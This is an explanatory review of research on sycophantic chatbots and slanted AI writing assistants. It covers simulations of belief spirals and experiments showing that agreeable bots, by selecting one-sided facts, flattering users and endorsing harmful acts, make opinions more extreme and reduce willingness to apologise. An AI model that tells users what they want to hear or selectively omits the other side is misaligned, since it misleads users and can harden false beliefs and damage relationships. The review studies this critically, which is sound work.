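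A user starts at even odds between two states of the world, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each round, the user voices one of the two, choosing it with the probability they currently give it. The bot privately receives two new facts, which the paper compares to the day's headlines. Each fact points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5. An impartial bot reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic bot reports whatever most strengthens the view the user just voiced, and in the basic version it may make something up. The user then updates their belief. The bot is sycophantic in a fixed share of rounds and impartial in the rest, but the user is naive and always assumes it is impartial.

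Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% confident of the falsehood at any point. With an impartial bot, this almost never happened. With a bot that was sycophantic in every round and could invent facts, it happened in half of the conversations. Such a bot's replies contain no information about the truth, so the user ends up certain of whichever view they voiced first.

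Restricting the bot to true facts made these spirals rarer but did not stop them. They still became more common as sycophancy increased, and even a bot that was sycophantic in one round out of ten produced significantly more of them than an impartial one. Chandra and colleagues compare the truth-only bot to a chatbot that looks up and cites its sources but has still been trained to please.

A single case shows where the effect comes from. The paper does not work it through, so the figures below are a separate calculation from its likelihoods. Suppose vaccines are safe, the bot is always sycophantic but truthful, and the user voices the false view in every round. Both facts point towards safety with probability 3/5 × 3/5 = 36%. In the other 64% of rounds, at least one true fact supports the false view, and the bot reports it. The naive user multiplies the odds on the false view by (3/5)/(2/5)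 = 1.5 after a supporting fact and divides them by 1.5 after an opposing one. Since the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, the log-odds move towards the falsehood by an average of

(0.64 − 0.36) × 0.405 ≈ 0.11 per round

Over 20 rounds this adds up to about 2.27, or odds of nearly 10 to 1, which means 91% belief in something false. Results vary by chance, but about 86% of users would finish the 20 rounds thinking the falsehood more likely than the truth. An impartial bot reports a fact that favors the truth 60% of the time, so on average it moves the same user toward the truth by (0.6 − 0.4) × 0.405 ≈ 0.08 per round.

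The table extends the calculation to a bot with ten facts to choose from and to a user who knows exactly how the bot picks them. The last column shows the belief that corresponds to the average log-odds.

| Bot | User assumes | Average move in log-odds per round | Belief in the falsehood after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | Impartial | 0.08 towards the truth | 16% |
| Sycophantic, two facts | Impartial | 0.11 towards the falsehood | 91% |
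| Sycophantic, ten facts | Impartial | 0.40 towards the falsehood | over 99.9% |
| Sycophantic, two facts | Sycophantic | 0.12 towards the truth | 9% |
| Sycophantic, ten facts | Sycophantic | 0.02 towards the truth | 41% |

A bot with ten facts can find one that suits the user in over 99% of rounds, and the naive user's confidence would pass 91% in six rounds rather than 20. A language model is closer to this case, since it can produce far more than two points about free buses.

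Users who know the two-fact bot's selection rule learn slightly faster from it than they would from an impartial bot. They expect support, so they give it little weight, and when the bot finds none, they take that as strong evidence against their view. With ten facts, users rarely get this evidence, because the bot can almost always find support whichever view is true. Similarly, an assistant could produce ten arguments for nearly any policy, so the fact that it produced ten for the bus user is almost no evidence that free buses are a good idea, though the content of a particular argument might be.

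It is a harsh assumption that the user voices the falsehood every time. In the simulations users also voice the truth, and a sycophantic bot then helps them. When the user voices the true view, a supporting fact is available 84% of the time, and the log-odds move 0.28 towards the truth. With both cases combined, a user who faces an always-sycophantic, truthful bot with two facts drifts towards the truth on average if their belief in the falsehood is below about 71%, and away from it if their belief is higher. A truthful but sycophantic bot is therefore most dangerous to people who are already fairly sure of something false, or who keep asking about the same side.

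The model also assumes that the facts are independent and that each has a known likelihood ratio. But arguments for a policy overlap (quicker boarding and shorter journeys are partly the same benefit), so a careful person would not treat ten of them as ten separate pieces of evidence, and their beliefs should drift more slowly than the model predicts.

### A user who knows about the selection

Chandra and colleagues also modelled a user who knows that the bot may be sycophantic but not how often. This user starts out treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then estimates the true rate from the replies while also learning about vaccines. Spirals became much rarer. With a bot that could invent facts, they were still significantly more common than with an impartial bot when the rate of sycophancy was between 10% and 50%. Above 50% they declined, because the user could quickly tell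 that the bot agreed with everything. With a bot restricted to the truth, spirals were more common than with an impartial bot at rates of 20% and above. The truthful bot was more dangerous to these informed users than the one that made things up, probably because selecting among true facts leaves fewer signs of sycophancy.

The paper's title makes this sound worse than it is. A user who starts at even odds and understands how the bot works can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most one time in 99, averaged over the rates of sycophancy they considered possible. The rules of probability guarantee this limit for anyone who updates correctly on a correct model. The naive user's model of the bot is mistaken, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. "Ideal" in the title describes only how that user updates, not what they assume about the source. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates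 still matter when chatbots have around a billion users, which is fair.

Real people fall well short of the informed user, even when they know what is missing. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked people in a laboratory to estimate the average of six random numbers, each between 50 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess, plus others only if needed to make up three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

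In one round, people who had guessed "above" saw 130, 130, 150 and 70. The two missing numbers had to be low, with an expected value of 70 each. Including them as 70s gives an estimate of 103, while averaging only the visible numbers gives 120. The median answer was 110, compared with 103 in a group that saw 70s in place of the missing numbers. Most people with a consistent method either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely. Practice with feedback did not help, but an on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see roughly halved the error. People with better school grades made smaller errors, whereas cognitive ability made no difference to myside bias in Toplak and Stanovich's study.

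Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, found the same problem with verbal arguments. Students read about legal disputes and predicted how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides favored the plaintiff. Some students read only one side, and the experimenters repeatedly told them so. Those who read the plaintiff's case predicted 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, those who read the defendant's case predicted 9.5, and those who read both predicted 11.3. Students who read one side also gave narrower ranges around their predictions, showing more confidence, though they were generally less accurate.

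In a later experiment, half of the students first rated whether the unseen side's arguments would be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. This cut the gap between the two groups' predictions from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, they rated the other side as only slightly weaker, which suggests that they had failed to think about it rather than thought poorly of it. Knowing that the evidence was one-sided was not enough, just as warnings failed in experiments on writing with a biased assistant.

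Nobody in the jury study had a stake in either party, and the number puzzles also carried low stakes, as Batista and Griffiths acknowledge. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested people on their own choices, comparing a control group with people who discussed a decision with a chatbot, and found more mixed results. A sycophantic chatbot widened the confidence gap between people who leaned in opposite directions, as both models predict. An ordinary chatbot narrowed it, though the narrowing was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. In the number puzzle, however, the ordinary chatbot had been about as bad as one told to confirm. The tasks may explain the difference, because someone who states a rule and waits for examples invites confirmation, while a conversation about a decision gives the chatbot more chances to mention something the user left out.

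## What agreeable chatbots do to users' beliefs

Several experiments start with people who already hold a view on gun control or on who was to blame for a quarrel, and measure their views after they talk to a chatbot.

The earliest work looked at how people search for information. *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024) compared ordinary web search with search through a language model. People's queries were more one-sided with the language model, and even more so when the model shared their opinion. This is selective exposure, the habit of seeking out agreeable information. It doesn't show whether anyone's opinion changes as a result.

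### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people in total. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty about it, talked briefly with GPT-4o, and rated both again. One group's chatbot was instructed to validate and affirm the participant's view. Another group's was "disagreeable", with instructions to question that view and open the person up to alternatives. A third group used GPT-4o with no special instructions, and a control group chatted with it about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people and GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal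 healthcare.

Opinions shifted in the expected direction, but only slightly. According to Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, the sycophantic chatbot increased attitude extremity, the distance of a view from the midpoint of the scale, by 2.68 percentage points, and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and the paper's abstract reports that it reduced certainty too. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who started at 80 would move to about 83 after talking to the sycophantic chatbot and about 78 after the disagreeable one. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* summarises these results by saying that the instructed chatbots "sometimes" shifted attitudes, so the effects were probably not uniform. Participants rated their own views before and after one brief conversation, so the results can't show whether the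 change lasted.

GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to. With roughly 270 people in each group, they could easily have missed a small effect.

Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, though both were following instructions to take a side. They also preferred the sycophantic ones and chose to talk to them more often. This suggests that users often won't correct for a slanted source, because they can't discount a slant they haven't noticed.

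### Facts or validation

A sycophantic chatbot usually both gives the user facts that support their view and tells them that the view is a good one. The ten arguments for free buses provide supporting material without any praise, so it matters a great deal whether the supporting material or the praise changes people's minds.

The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues separated the effect of providing facts from the effect of validating or disagreeing. It had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots each came in two versions, one that provided facts about the topic and one that only validated or disagreed.

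People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot ended up with more extreme views than people who talked to the disagreeable one, but Iyer reports that this happened only when the chatbots provided facts. The researchers conclude that one-sided facts drove the effects on extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

This result compares agreement with disagreement, so it doesn't show how much of the gap comes from supporting facts making people more extreme and how much from opposing facts making them less extreme. Both seem to contribute, since the two effects were similar in size against the control group (2.68 points up and 2.28 down).

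The experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* independently supports the main conclusion. It measured the share of arguments in each chatbot's replies that supported the user's leaning, how much the chatbot agreed with the user, and how much it flattered them. Of these, the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of whether people with opposite leanings moved closer together, and flattery was the worst.

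So if a developer removed every compliment from a model's replies, the model would be less pleasant to talk to, but most of its effect on opinions would remain, because the bus user would still get one-sided arguments.

The result also bears on whether an assistant might harden opinions by supplying new reasons or by taking the place of someone who would object. If merely having an objector were enough, the disagreeable chatbot should have moderated people's views even without facts, compared with the sycophantic one. But according to Mercier and Sperber's theory, people change their minds when they hear a good argument, and a chatbot that disagrees without giving facts is a poor stand-in for a sceptical colleague. If new reasons harden opinions, opposing arguments should move people more than supporting ones, because people have usually thought less about the case against their view and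 the arguments should be newer to them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found no evidence that opposing arguments were more strongly associated with changes in people's choices than supporting ones.

### Personal conflicts

When a user asks a chatbot for advice about a quarrel, the other person is usually not there to present their case. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the chatbot sides with the user in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

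They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or was planning to do. The paper says that models did this "49% more often than humans", which is easy to misread. On general requests for advice, humans endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rates were 38 to 55 percentage points higher, according to the news site The Decoder. The least approving model therefore endorsed the user's action 77% of the time, about twice as often as humans did. These rates count only replies that took an explicit position, which for the median model meant 885 of its replies to 3,027 questions.

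The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They picked posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed harmful acts described to them, such as lying about having sent some documents, in 47% of cases on average.

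Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effect on users. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or agreed with the community that it was wrong. In the third, people talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their past. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after an affirming reply than after a disapproving one.

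| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

These effects are much larger than the shifts in political opinion. Most Americans have heard the arguments about gun control for years, while someone who asks for advice about a quarrel may still be making up their mind. The effects are smallest in the most realistic case, when people ask about their own conflicts.

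Participants also wrote messages to the other person, the closest these experiments came to measuring behaviour. After the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after the affirming one.

A friendlier tone didn't change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it, but it didn't influence them any more. The content seems to matter most here too. The sycophantic replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which is the same kind of omission as in the bus reply. Yet participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

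The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral condition. Approval and disapproval had different effects, but the difference could come mostly from the disapproving replies, which may have persuaded people that they had behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that participants often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral chatbot. A model wrote each of its replies without any instruction to take a side, and a second model call removed any remaining validating language. In a study of 1,099 people discussing interpersonal conflicts, those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who talked to the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective.

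This suggests that disapproval caused much of the effect in the earlier experiments, although the two papers measured different things. Users may also take neutral replies as approval, in which case removing the validation from a reply would not make it harmless. Someone who has behaved badly may need to hear the other person's side, which a reply that is neutral in tone can still leave out.

### Decisions with and without a chatbot

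If people would otherwise have decided alone, the relevant comparison is with no conversation. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* makes this comparison with 1,510 Americans, who each did ten tasks from a set of 30. The tasks included sharing money with a stranger, investing, estimating a tax bill, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10% inflation. Most tasks involved real money. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided immediately or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. An ordinary chatbot had a prompt that imitated consumer products such as ChatGPT. A more sycophantic version had the same prompt plus an instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

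Without a chatbot, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. It moved the two groups towards each other by similar amounts, and the estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82.3% had expected the gap to widen. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was about the same as without any conversation.

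The ordinary chatbot favored the participant's side. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported that side, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. This measure is similar to Perkins's myside share, which was 83% for students writing without prompting. The tasks and counting methods differ, so the comparison is loose, but a chatbot that devotes 38% of its arguments to the other side may well offer more opposition than people would have come up with themselves. That could explain why a slanted chatbot can still have a moderating effect.

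Sycophancy still did harm, because it removed a correction that people would otherwise have received. A sufficiently one-sided reply also seems likely to push people apart. A straight line through the two chatbots' averages reaches zero effect when about 80% of the considerations are supportive. At 100%, the share in the bus reply, it implies that the gap would widen by a little over 0.2 standard deviations. The paper doesn't make this calculation, which extends well beyond the averages it is based on.

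The paper's explanation is that people expect chatbots to be agreeable and allow for it, so sycophancy does damage only when it exceeds what they are used to. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot had a stronger moderating effect on people who used AI at least weekly. But Rathje and colleagues found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. People can discount an adviser's enthusiasm without consciously thinking of the adviser as biased, but nobody has shown that users do this.

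Chatbots may also give everyone much the same information. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) mentions an argument by the *Financial Times*'s data editor that AI tends to move users towards mainstream opinion and expert judgement, which would bring opposite groups closer together. In tasks with a correct answer, people who had talked to the ordinary chatbot made more accurate decisions, by 0.12 standard deviations.

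How far this applies to the bus user depends on how settled their opinion is. The participants stated a leaning only minutes after reading about each task. Like Perkins's undecided adults, they may have been less one-sided, and so more open to an adviser's objections. Someone who has campaigned for free buses for five years could react differently.

### Ordinary chatbots compared with instructed ones

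Most of the harmful effects come from chatbots that researchers told to agree with users. Whether ordinary chatbots are nearly as harmful seems to depend on the subject.

In politics, they apparently don't, or at least GPT-4o didn't. For the 30 decision tasks, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* tested 102 other models on the same opening messages, including several models from the second half of 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing considerations on average, but all were less one-sided than the deliberately sycophantic chatbot, and about three quarters were less one-sided than the ordinary one in the experiment. One-sidedness has shown no significant trend since 2024.

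The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"; Lee, 2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem of their own with a chatbot. One chatbot validated their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour. People liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging one felt that they had learned more and wrote longer replies that explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. These results don't show, however, that the default chatbot changed what people believed about their relationships.

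The live conversations in the study by Cheng and colleagues support the same conclusion. They checked that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Anthropic, which makes Claude, found a similar pattern across subjects when it ran an automatic classifier on real conversations in which people asked for personal guidance. According to figures quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, sycophantic behaviour appeared in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier flagged signs such as excessive praise and an unwillingness to push back, so a plain list of ten true arguments for one side might easily go undetected.

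The number puzzle that Batista and Griffiths used doesn't quite fit this pattern. The default model confirmed people's guesses even though the subject had no emotional content, perhaps because stating a guess was enough to prompt agreement.

The user in the bus request asks for arguments in favour, which in effect instructs the chatbot to take their side. The default chatbot in the political experiment had no such instruction, so the fact-giving sycophantic chatbot is probably the better guide to how the ten arguments affect the user. However, the people in the experiment did not know that their chatbot had instructions to take their side, whereas the bus user knows what they asked for. The effect should be smaller if the user remembers this and makes allowances for it, but Enke's participants often failed to do so even though they knew the selection rule.

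### Repeated conversations

Nearly all of these conversations lasted minutes, and the researchers measured the effects straight afterwards. The main exception is a three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, who assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to a control group with no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The topics involved possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical support could do some harm.

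People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their perspectives than those who talked to the challenging one, but not significantly more than those who talked to the neutral one. Certainty stayed level or fell slightly over the three weeks. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one also did not reduce intellectual humility or make people more likely to rate themselves as better than the average person. Rathje and colleagues had reported that sycophantic chatbots inflated people's ratings of themselves on traits such as intelligence and empathy after a single brief conversation.

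The experiment thus showed no sign of the growing confidence that the mathematical models predict, but it was not well suited to detecting it. Those models describe a user who returns repeatedly to the same question, while these participants chose a topic from a list of 16 each time, and the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. Commercial chatbots often do keep such a memory. Researchers at Penn State and MIT observed 38 people using a chatbot in daily life for two weeks and found that stored details about a user can make the chatbot more likely to agree with them in long conversations.

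Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but by the end their preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than the neutral group's. They also reported being slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70). In a separate experiment with 592 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people feel more strongly that they had already talked the matter through enough.

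That last result is relevant to whether an assistant replaces the sceptical colleague. The people in the three-week experiment spent no less time with others, but someone can see their friends as often as before and still not raise a problem they feel they have already discussed with the assistant.

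## What writing with an assistant does to arguments and opinions

People who ask an assistant for arguments often want them for something they are writing. The bus user might turn the ten reasons into a letter to the council, or begin the letter and let an assistant complete the sentences. Either way, they present the arguments as their own, and older psychology research suggests that doing this can change what a person believes.

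Most experiments on writing with an assistant use one that has its own slant, so the results can't show directly whether assistants strengthen myside bias. But researchers can use these experiments to trace an argument from the assistant's suggestion into the writer's text, and then into the writer's opinion.

### Suggestions from a slanted assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) gave the first demonstration on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. One group wrote unaided. The other two had an autocomplete assistant running on GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT. Whenever a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word with the tab key. Hidden instructions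 made one group's assistant argue that social media is good for society and the other group's assistant argue that it is bad.

The researchers had to insert those instructions twice, at the start and just before the writer's latest sentence. With only the first, the model switched to the writer's side if the writer argued strongly enough. An ordinary autocomplete would presumably have extended whatever case the writer was already making. The design removed this myside version of the problem.

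The posts clearly reflected the assistant's slant. Independent judges labelled the sentences, and in the unaided group 38% of sentences argued that social media is bad and 28% that it is good. According to the paper, writers with the favourable assistant were twice as likely to argue that it is good, and writers with the critical one were twice as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so "twice as likely" probably means twice the odds. If so, the share of favourable sentences would have risen from 28% to about 44% with the favourable assistant.

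Some writers may have accepted suggestions to finish sooner. On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), the assistant moved the posts of people who took less than 160 seconds by 0.38 points, and those of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20. So haste explains part of the effect, but people who took their time still wrote noticeably slanted posts. On average, writers accepted only 11.5% of their sentences in full from the assistant, and wrote 63% without accepting any suggested words.

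People's opinions shifted less than the posts they wrote. Opinions shifted by 0.22 standard deviations with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one, while the posts shifted by about 0.5. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The researchers did not ask for opinions beforehand, in case people felt bound by their answers. They asked afterwards what people had thought before the task, but the assistant had slightly influenced those recollections.

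*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes them in detail. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some wrote with an assistant that favoured testing, and some read a fixed list of the assistant's arguments before writing on their own. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did.

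In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who used it moved from their earlier positions towards its position, while the control group's positions did not change. Measuring opinions before and after gives stronger evidence than comparing groups only afterwards, and the range of topics makes it unlikely that the effect is peculiar to social media or school tests.

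Half a point is an eighth of the length of the scale, which is a good deal more than the shift of about three points in 100 after a conversation with a sycophantic chatbot about gun control. But the first figure measures movement towards a position the assistant chose, while the second measures movement away from the midpoint in whichever direction the person already leaned. Someone with a firm view has much more room to move towards the other side than to move further out on their own side.

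### Writers seldom noticed the slant

According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026), roughly three quarters of the people who used the slanted assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that it had influenced their thinking.

In the 2023 experiment, writers were less likely to notice the assistant's slant when they agreed with it. Only 10% of those writers noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose views it contradicted, even though the suggestions were equally slanted. Writers who agreed with the assistant also accepted more of its text. Jakesch and colleagues worked out who agreed from the same after-the-fact recollections, so the split is approximate, but it fits Wolfe and Kurby's finding that people judge arguments for their own side leniently. The bus user already supports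 free buses, so they are less likely to notice the slant when an assistant completes their letter with more reasons for them.

### Why writing might change the writer's mind

The simplest explanation is that the assistant mentions a benefit or drawback the writer had not considered, and the writer reasonably takes it into account.

A second group of explanations involves *self-persuasion*, the finding that arguments people produce or elaborate themselves influence them more than arguments from someone else. In interviews about the 2026 experiments, lead author Sterling Williams-Ceci listed three ways it could happen. People may dislike a mismatch between what they wrote and what they think, and adjust the opinion they report to fit the text (cognitive dissonance). They may have no firm view and infer one from what they wrote (self-perception). Or writing on one side may bring that side's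 considerations to mind, and people then remember those when asked their opinion (biased scanning).

People who read the fixed list also got the assistant's arguments, but their opinions moved less than those of people who wrote with autocomplete. This is the best evidence that information alone doesn't fully explain the effect. But the two conditions differ in how the arguments are presented as well as in who does the writing. A list is easy to skim, whereas autocomplete text appears at the cursor and responds to the sentence in progress. Autocomplete could have had a larger effect partly because people paid more attention to the same arguments.

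Jakesch and colleagues give another reason, though a limited one, to doubt that information explains all of the assistant's influence. If the assistant had gradually convinced people, their posts should have become more slanted as they went on, but the slant was there from the first sentence and did not grow. However, the posts contained the assistant's own words, so they would have been slanted from the start even if it had convinced nobody.

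The self-persuasion explanations also don't easily account for the people who accepted none of the suggested text. They were about 30% of participants in the first 2026 experiment, and Dolan reports that their opinions still shifted, even though they had no words from the assistant to justify or to infer a view from. Because these people selected themselves, they may have differed from the control group in other ways, so the size of their shift is uncertain.

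The writers might also have absorbed the assistant's ideas and put them in their own words. To test this, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, used logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment and sorted the suggestions and posts into 20 topics, such as addiction, bullying and keeping in touch with friends. When writers saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared somewhere in their post were 3.97 times as high, and the odds that it appeared in text they had typed themselves were 1.65 times as high. Each suggestion on a topic was associated with about two more self-written words on it.

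Some of that association must come from writers influencing the suggestions. Autocomplete continues what the writer has begun, so someone already writing about addiction will see suggestions about addiction. But the researchers assigned the assistants at random, and, as expected, people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and loneliness, while people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Both groups covered a narrower range of subjects than people who wrote alone.

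Bhat and colleagues also had 19 new people write with a slanted assistant, then interviewed them while replaying the session on screen. Many described losing their own line of thought when a suggestion appeared. They switched to asking whether they agreed with the suggested sentence, which took less effort than asking themselves what they thought about social media. If they agreed, or at least didn't disagree, they kept it and added an example from their own lives. One person who had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media ended up discussing fake news and harassment.

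The timings from the larger experiment are consistent with these accounts. Writers took about 31% of their text from the assistant but finished only 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone. Suggestions were on their screens for 109 to 112 of about 250 seconds. With an assistant, the unaided writers' pauses would have triggered about 72 seconds of suggestions. The researchers attribute at least the remaining 37 to 42 seconds to reading and judging suggestions.

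A few people argued against the assistant's view. One, whose assistant was much more positive about social media than they were, said its suggestions made them want to argue back, and another wrote a critical passage on a topic the assistant had praised. If people infer their opinions from their own text, writing a rebuttal should make these writers more convinced of what they already believed. But if suggestions work by making one side's considerations easier to recall, these writers might drift towards the assistant's side even though they rejected its suggestions. The interviews can't settle which explanation is right, but in both cases the writer has to deal with an opposing argument, which they wouldn't have to do with a one-sided list in their favour.

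If an assistant follows the writer's lead, all of these explanations predict that the writer's existing opinion will grow stronger. The bus user's letter would contain new reasons, in the user's own voice, for something they already believed. If self-persuasion is part of the cause, writing the letter should harden their opinion more than reading the ten arguments would. Nobody in these experiments used such an assistant, so these remain predictions.

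### Warnings about the slant

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people before they wrote that the assistant was biased and told others straight afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in their opinions. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* (2026) quotes Mor Naaman, the study's senior author, as saying, "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted." If people were influenced because they didn't notice the slant, telling them about it should have helped.

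The researchers had expected the warnings to work because similar ones protect people against misinformation. The difference may be that people can discard a claim once they learn it is false, whereas arguments from a slanted source can be true and still leave out the other side. One person whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed said they accepted critical suggestions because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong". A warning gives such a person no reason to change what they wrote, and it doesn't supply what the assistant left out.

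Williams-Ceci suggests that a warning might have to appear alongside the suggestions. Enke's number experiment supports this idea, since an on-screen reminder to think about the missing numbers roughly halved people's errors. But that reminder both specified what to think about and came at the right moment, so it is hard to say which of the two mattered.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested well-timed warnings on 669 people who were writing about British political issues. A pop-up appeared before people edited an AI-written paragraph and again before they chose between that paragraph and their own. One version, which warned that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, had no reliable effect on how often people edited the paragraph or preferred it. The researchers conclude that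 people are unlikely to accept such text because they are unaware of this tendency. The study measured what people did with the paragraph, not their opinions afterwards, so it doesn't rule out Williams-Ceci's suggestion, but it makes a bare warning look less promising, even a well-timed one.

### Assistants with no assigned slant

People rarely use an assistant that has been secretly instructed to oppose fracking. An ordinary assistant could have at least three effects: it could pull everyone towards the opinions it tends to express, make each writer sound surer of their own, or move everyone towards the middle. There is some evidence for each.

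In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models short texts that people had written on 13 contested topics. They asked for drafts or improved versions that preserved the original meaning, and scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). On most topics, the models shifted the scores in a consistent direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The shifts correlated only moderately (*r* = 0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly, and on atheism they went the opposite way. So a developer can't rely on a model's stated opinions to predict how it will edit.

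Tsirtsis and colleagues also model what happens when everyone on a social network uses the same assistant. Here is an example with made-up numbers. Suppose everybody starts at 0.5, and each person's opinion is always 20% their original view and 80% the average of what they see others post. The assistant moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.8, so the first edit takes a post from 0.5 to 0.53. Opinions settle at the value *x* for which

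*x* = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9*x* + 0.1 × 0.8)

This gives about 0.59, nearly three times the shift from a single edit, because people respond to edited posts and the assistant then edits their responses. In this model the assistant acts like an extra neighbour who influences everyone and whose opinion never changes. It would bring people's opinions closer together, though around a view that none of them started with.

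The British study found the second pattern. In its main experiment, Röttger and colleagues asked 1,501 people to give their views on three proposals each. Participants expressed each view as a rating from 0 to 100, as bullet points and as a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on one of these three forms. Participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion, but they made edits only 23% of the time, and these were usually small. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and about half of those who did said that it expressed their opinion better.

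Other people rated the paragraphs on scales from 0 to 100 without knowing where they came from. They judged the writers' opinions to be 4.5 points more extreme in the AI-assisted paragraphs than in the same writers' own, and the writers to be 7.8 points more confident. The overall effect was similar for all three models. Assistance raised apparent confidence most for tentative writers. The increase was 18.3 points for those whose own paragraphs were at the 10th percentile for apparent confidence, compared with 2.6 points for those at the 90th.

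This exaggeration is closer to myside bias than anything in the autocomplete experiments, because it follows the direction of the writer's own view. But the finding concerns how readers saw the writers, not what the writers came to believe. If people infer their opinions from their text, approving a more extreme paragraph as a fair statement of their view should make that view more extreme, but this still needs to be tested.

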